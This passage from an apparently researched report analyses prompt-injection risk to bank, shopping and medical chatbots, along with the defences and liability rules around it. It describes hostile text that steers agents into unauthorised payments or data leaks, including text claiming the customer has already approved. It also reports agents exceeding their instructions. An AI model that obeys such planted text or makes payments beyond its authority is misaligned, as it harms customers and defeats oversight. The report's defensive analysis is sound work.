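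Narrow permissions limit the harm in conversations that remain exposed to hostile text. An assistant that answers questions about spending needs to read transactions but not add a payee. A more flexible method is *information-flow control*, in which ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and what it has influenced. Microsoft has developed a version called FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect prompt injection "deterministically", meaning by a fixed rule rather than the model's judgement. Such a rule could block any payment whose account number came from a stranger's text.

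That rule would also block many honest requests, including any request to pay an uploaded bill. A bank could instead ask the customer to approve such payments, but security would then depend on her checking each one carefully.

Software can also control what leaves the conversation. Blockchain News, relaying a March 2026 post by OpenAI, describes a feature called Safe Url. If the model has been fooled into sending details from a conversation to an outside address, the software shows the user what it would send and lets her approve or stop it. A bank can be stricter and let its chatbot display links only to the bank's own pages. That would remove the link from a phishing message like the one at bunq, but it wouldn't block a message that asks a customer to type her password into the chat.

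A bank loses very little by blocking links, but a shopping chatbot is partly meant to send people to other sites. A short list of approved shops would keep out most of the clones, but also many small, honest sellers.

### Asking the customer first

OpenAI has tested agents with and without a *confirmation policy*, an instruction that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The agents worked in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse.

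| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the policy, Luna made fewer unauthorised transactions than the much newer Astra did without it. For an operator with an older model, adding a few sentences of instruction reduced these transactions about as much as upgrading the model would. Astra leaked data in 4.3 percent of cases without the policy and 4.5 percent with it, which is no clear difference.

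These tasks contained traps but no hostile text, so they don't show how well the policy withstands an attack. The policy's weakness is that the model has to apply it. According to OpenAI figures relayed in thezvi's commentary *GPT 5.5*, that model asked for confirmation in 94 percent of the cases that required it, and in almost 100 percent of those involving financial transactions. An attacker could try to lower these rates with text claiming that the customer has already agreed.

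Confirmation outside the chat removes this weakness, because ordinary software holds the payment until the customer approves it. The software should copy the payee and amount from the payment order to the approval screen. If the model writes the text on that screen, a fooled model can describe a transfer to a thief as the monthly rent.

The customer still has to read the screen, and the experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that many people would miss a false payment. Because genuine requests vastly outnumber false ones, people also have a strong incentive to tap "approve" without looking.

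The invented payment chatbot from the expected-loss example illustrates the scale. In its million conversations a month, hostile text leads to 50 false payments, each costing customers $300. Suppose one conversation in ten ends in a genuine payment, each approval takes five seconds, and customers stop half of the false payments.

| | Approve every payment | Approve only payments to new payees |
|---|---|---|
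| Approvals a month | About 100,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share that are false | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Customers' time | 139 hours | 7 hours |
| Loss prevented | $7,500 | $7,500 |

The second column assumes that 5 percent of genuine payments and all false ones go to new payees. Asking customers only about payments to new payees then prevents the same loss with a twentieth of the interruptions. It may well prevent more, because people probably read a question more carefully when they rarely see it. It doesn't protect against an attacker the customer has already paid, such as a dishonest shop.

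### Limits, delays and false alarms

A payment limit works even if the customer approves every payment. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares the agent to a support worker who can issue refunds, while other software caps the amount and flags suspicious patterns. The cap should cover a day or a week as well as a single payment, or an attacker could use hostile text to request ten small transfers instead. A low cap would prevent the agent from paying rent, so a bank might let customers raise it for payees they already know.

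Delaying a payment gives customers time to discover a false one before the money leaves their account. The delay helps only if they hear about the payment from something other than the chatbot, such as a text message from the bank's payment system, because a fooled chatbot may leave the payment out of its summary. Delays are a problem for people with urgent bills, but a bank can reduce this by delaying only the first payment to each new payee.

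Automatic filters interrupt users only when they raise a false alarm. The closest measured figures are for chatbots refusing harmless requests, not for injection filters. According to Help Net Security, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82 percent of harmless requests, down from 3.05 percent for Haiku 4.5. The test used questions on sensitive topics, so the rate for ordinary banking questions is probably lower. At the newer model's rate, a health service that received a million harmless questions on sensitive topics a month would turn away 8,200 of them, and some of the people asking might have nobody else to ask.

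Developers sometimes accept more false alarms on purpose. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for the filters against misuse of Opus 5.5 in computer security while it worked to reduce their false alarms. The warning prompt that helped GPT-5 reject invented medical terms may also cause more false alarms.

### A clinician's signature

For a medical chatbot, the equivalent of the approval screen is a clinician who signs off each prescription. In the first months of Utah's pilot, doctors wanted more information for 9 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, or about one in 11. Reviewing every renewal may be worthwhile for a blood thinner, but it loses much of the saving the pilot was meant to achieve.

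The information a clinician sees matters as much as her sign-off, because the chatbot's answer alone may not reveal that someone manipulated it. A service could show her the original prescription record before the chatbot's recommendation. That would take her longer, but it should reduce the tendency, found in the Columbia study, to defer to an AI tool's first suggestion.

Reviewing only a sample costs far less, but the sample is much more likely to include a repeated attack than a single one. A 5 percent sample, the lower end of what Utah plans for its third phase, misses a single manipulated renewal 95 percent of the time. If an attacker uses the same trick 100 times, the repetition helps the doctor, because the chance that at least one case lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 percent. She still has to recognise the manipulation, and because the reviews are monthly,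 some patients may have been taking the drug for weeks by then.

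## Rulings and rules on who bears the loss

If hostile text gets past an operator's defences, the law determines whether the customer, the operator or somebody else bears the loss. The best-known rulings on chatbots concern ordinary errors. Lawmakers wrote the main payment rules before AI agents existed, and banks have started rewriting their contracts.

### A wrong answer about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The answer linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after flying. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price. Air Canada then refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot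 had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. He found that Moffatt had proved all five required elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was wrong, it had been careless, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt suffered a loss as a result.

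Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and his summary is often mistaken for the airline's own words. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

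The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (Two ten-dollar slips in the decision's arithmetic left Moffatt C$20 short.)

The conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place before ChatGPT's release, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the answer may have been an outdated preset reply. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the case as one about AI hallucination. The kind of chatbot made no difference to Rivers, who held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

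If a stranger's hostile text had caused the same wrong answer, the argument would probably have been about carelessness. After the demonstration at bunq, a bank that still feeds payment references to its model without safeguards could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. A bank fooled by an entirely new method would have a better defence. *Moffatt* offers little guidance on how much care is enough, because Air Canada mainly argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site.

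The decision also leaves open whether a company can protect itself through its contract, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never submitted them. The chatbot had only made a statement, so the case doesn't settle who pays when an agent moves money. FAnews' *Company is liable for Chatbot Miscommunications holds Canadian Tribunal* points out that this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though they may persuade them.

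Customers who write the hostile text themselves are in a much weaker position. The man who got a dealer's chatbot to offer him a Chevrolet for a dollar could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the offer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a related idea, *apparent authority*, under which a business may be bound by what it led customers to believe its representative could do. In the article's example, a shop's chatbot gave an unauthorized discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide.

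### Rulings in Munich and Hangzhou

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google's system had confused the publishers with dishonest companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because the software "rewrites and judges" search results in its own words, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The injunction is temporary, and Google said in June that the decision wasn't final.

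Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode’s incorrect* reports that the court also worried about a "protection gap". None of the websites Google cited had made the false claims, so the publishers would have had nobody else to sue. This concern would be weaker after an attack, since the victim could in principle sue whoever planted the claim, but the court's point about Google's own words would still apply.

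A Chinese court was more lenient towards a developer whose chatbot invented a university campus and promised its user 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system can't make legally binding promises and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to speak for it. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court classed the chatbot as a service, so the developer would be liable only if at fault.

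The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with *Moffatt* less than the outcomes suggest, because Air Canada's liability was also based on fault. The main difference is that Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily check, while the Chinese chatbot described somebody else's campus. By that reasoning, a bank is more likely to be liable when its assistant misstates a fee than a developer is when its general chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug.

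### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Under payment law, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief uses her card, the bank usually has to refund her. If a thief persuades her to send the money herself, her rights depend on where she lives.

| | Payment she didn't authorise | Payment she made because someone deceived her |
|---|---|---|
| US | Refund, less up to $50 or $500 if she reports a lost or stolen card in time | Usually no refund under the same federal rules |
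| EU | Refund, less up to €50 in some cases. She can lose everything if she was grossly negligent | Generally no refund under the 2015 payments directive |
| UK | Refund, less up to £35 in some cases, with a similar exception for gross negligence | Refund of up to £85,000 for most domestic bank transfers since October 2024, less up to £100 |

US rules define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts "without actual authority" and that doesn't benefit the customer. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave her "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, so a bank password probably qualifies. Under the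 traditional reading, a customer who lends her card to a relative bears the whole loss if he spends more than she allowed.

A payment by a deceived agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the plumber, and hostile text in the invoice makes it pay a thief. The agent resembles the relative with the card, because she authorised it to pay somebody. But the thief chose the payee, and she never gave the thief anything and gets no benefit from the payment.

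The customer's case is probably better if the agent belongs to the bank. She hasn't shared her password with an outsider, and US customers have long not been liable for fraudulent or mistaken transfers that a bank's employee starts. A court might treat the bank's software the same way, though the rule mentions only employees.

In the EU, sharing a password doesn't automatically make every later payment authorised, but a bank could argue that sharing it was grossly negligent. In the US, a customer's negligence can't increase their liability for an unauthorised transfer, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. The UK's refund rule is for deceived customers, but in this example only the agent was deceived.

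The time limits matter when an attack also hides the payment. US customers have 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer, counted from when the bank sends the statement that shows it. The CFPB gives the example of a customer who misses a $200 transfer on her statement and loses another $400 on day 61. If she reports the first transfer on day 62, she may have to bear the whole $400. A customer who reads only her assistant's summaries, and not the statement itself, could miss the deadline.

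A customer might also report the transfer to the bank's chatbot, which might not pass the report on. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns companies that such a conversation may trigger a legal process even if the chatbot never forwards the message. US rules accept notice given "in a reasonable manner", so the customer would have a good argument that she had met the reporting deadline.

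### Customers' own agents inside bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. An Axios reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their user name and password, which breaks the banks' terms. Axios's sources also said that some agents had phoned bank call centres and some seemed to have exceeded their instructions. Morgan Stanley, which blocks such agents, said it hadn't seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. None of these reports shows that hostile text fooled an agent.

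The banks responded by blocking agents, changing their terms, or both. The table draws on the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and, for Citi's terms, on TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

| Bank | May an outside agent log in as the customer? | Who bears the loss under the bank's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, who authorises everything the agent does (from 1 January 2027) |
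| Citi | No | The customer |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | The customer, because all the agent's transactions count as authorised (from 24 November 2026) |

TechRadar reports that Citi's terms apply even if somebody hacks the agent, and that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

Courts may not enforce these terms in every case. A US bank's contract can't make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than federal rules allow. In the new terms, banks try to avoid that limit by calling the agent's transfers authorised. When an agent misunderstands its owner and pays too much, the terms may add little to the existing rule about lending someone a card. When an agent follows a thief's instructions, the terms go further, and a court might decide that a contract can't treat the thief's choice as the customer's. Black Enterprise's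 *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override consumer law. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026) report in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* that a caller posing as Bank of America staff took control of a customer's phone and moved $106,000 out of his accounts. The bank refused a refund, arguing that the transfers were wires, which the federal limits on customers' losses don't cover. The ruling leaves room for claims over such transfers. A customer whose AI agent obeyed a thief could argue that the thief had taken control of her software in much the same way.

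The principle that companies answer for their chatbots may work against customers who use their own AI agents. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an argument by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. That makes Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, but it could also make a customer responsible for her agent. Much depends on whether the customer or the company that runs the agent counts as its deployer.

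Banks have good security reasons for keeping agents out. An agent with the customer's password has all her permissions, and its actions leave no separate record. Banks also have money at stake, because agents could move idle savings to accounts that pay better interest. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate cited by the National Law Review. Banks already offer a safer way to read data, which lets approved services see balances without a password or the power to move money. A federal rule that would have promoted such connections is held up in court and under revision.

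### Purchases by shopping agents

Target's terms now treat purchases by a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer, Black Enterprise reports. For credit card purchases, card law may matter more than such a clause. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the user had apparent authority. An AI agent would usually have apparent authority if the cardholder gave it the card.

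The card networks also let banks reverse a payment when goods don't arrive or don't match their description. This would help a customer whose order from a cloned shop never arrives, but not the victim of the false stock claims in the experiment by Louck and colleagues, whose agent bought a real product at its displayed price. She would have to complain that the seller had lied about whether the cheaper product was in stock. According to the National Law Review, the networks' standards for agents' purchases are likely to shape the rules as much as the banks' own contracts do.

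PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank handling a dispute may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Signed orders and approval screens provide evidence of what the shopper authorised, but they can also hurt her. If hostile text leads an agent to choose a bad product and the shopper approves it with her fingerprint, the record will show that she agreed to buy it.

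### Who should oversee automated prescriptions

US states license doctors, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic considers its refill system part of the practice of medicine, which would leave oversight to Utah. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, some experts think the system falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions. The company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA said it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots and has indicated a hands-off approach.

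The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues for FDA oversight because Utah's AI office is meant to encourage AI, while the FDA's main job is to protect patients. The board that oversees the pilot has five AI specialists and no doctors, and the head of the state's medical licensing board says he learned of the pilot from the news.

The case for Utah's pilot is that patients need refills now. Some wait weeks for an appointment to renew a drug they have taken for years, and those who run out may stop taking it. A pilot can also give a federal review evidence it would otherwise have to wait for. In response to concerns, Utah has already removed several drugs from the programme, including one for irregular heartbeats. Supporters of AI prescribing also argue that doctors are protecting their income.

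Doctronic's published evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side. In 500 consultations, its AI agreed with human doctors on 80 percent of diagnoses. The company also reported 99.2 percent agreement on treatment plans, apparently from the same cases. These figures concern urgent care rather than refills, and nobody in the study was trying to deceive the system. Mindgard later tried to deceive Doctronic's public chatbot.

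FDA review might improve security, because federal law requires makers of many internet-connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But Utah could require such a plan in its contract. If the FDA continues not to intervene, companies can expand through the states with the fewest requirements. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for medical AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing it.

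### The EU's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses adversarial text more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act classes only certain sensitive uses as high-risk, and most of the chatbots discussed here fall outside that category.

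| Chatbot | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, even one that can pay | Generally not |
| Bank's assistant for balances and payments | Generally not, unless it also assesses whether customers qualify for credit |
| General chatbot that answers health questions | Usually not |
| Medical chatbot that legally counts as a medical device | Yes, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device |
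| System that decides how urgently emergency patients need care | Yes |

The EU has postponed the duty until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even without the delay, the duty would not have covered most of the payment agents that companies launched in 2026.

Article 15 also doesn't give victims compensation. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the producer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody proves the producer was careless, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce that liability. This could help a patient whose medical chatbot had a weakness that an attacker exploited. The producer might argue that bad advice is information, not a defective product. A customer who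 lost only money couldn't claim under the directive.

### What liability does to security spending

An operator has a financial reason to prevent a loss only if it would have to bear some of it. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a month and prevents *n* successful attacks. If customers notice and prove a share *q* of such attacks, and the operator bears an amount *b* each time, the safeguard pays for itself when

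*nqb* > *c*.

The invented payment chatbot made 50 false payments a month, each with a net loss of $300. A safeguard that stops half of them saves $7,500 a month in total, so it is worth buying at $5,000. Whether the bank would buy it depends on the rule for who bears the loss. The figures in the table apply if customers prove every case.

| Rule | Bank bears per case | Bank saves a month | Does the safeguard pay for the bank? |
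|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bears $50, the bank the rest | $250 | $6,250 | Yes |
| The customer's bank and the thief's bank share the loss equally | $150 | $3,750 | No |
| Customer bears everything | $0 | $0 | No |

The second row resembles the UK's rule for deceived customers. It gives the customer's bank less reason to protect its chatbot but gives the bank that receives the money a reason to close thieves' accounts. Even under the first rule, the safeguard costs more than it saves if customers prove fewer than 80 percent of cases, which could easily happen with attacks that hide the payment. A bank that fears bad publicity may buy the safeguard anyway.

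Making customers pay would make sense if they could prevent the loss more easily than anyone else. They can decline to share their passwords, so the banks' new terms may discourage a risky habit. But a customer who has already shared her password can't inspect the text her agent reads or retrain the model. The agent's developer can do both, yet the banks' terms place none of the loss on the developer. The customer would have to recover her money from the developer herself.

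Insurance can restore some of an operator's incentive to secure its chatbot, or weaken it. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London introduced policies that cover claims against businesses over underperforming AI products, according to PYMNTS. An operator still gains from better security if the insurer tests chatbots and charges less for safer ones, but has less reason to improve security if everyone pays the same premium. The Utah pilot's malpractice insurance holds the AI to a doctor's standard, The Next Web reports, so the insurer has a reason to find out how easily a patient could mislead the AI.
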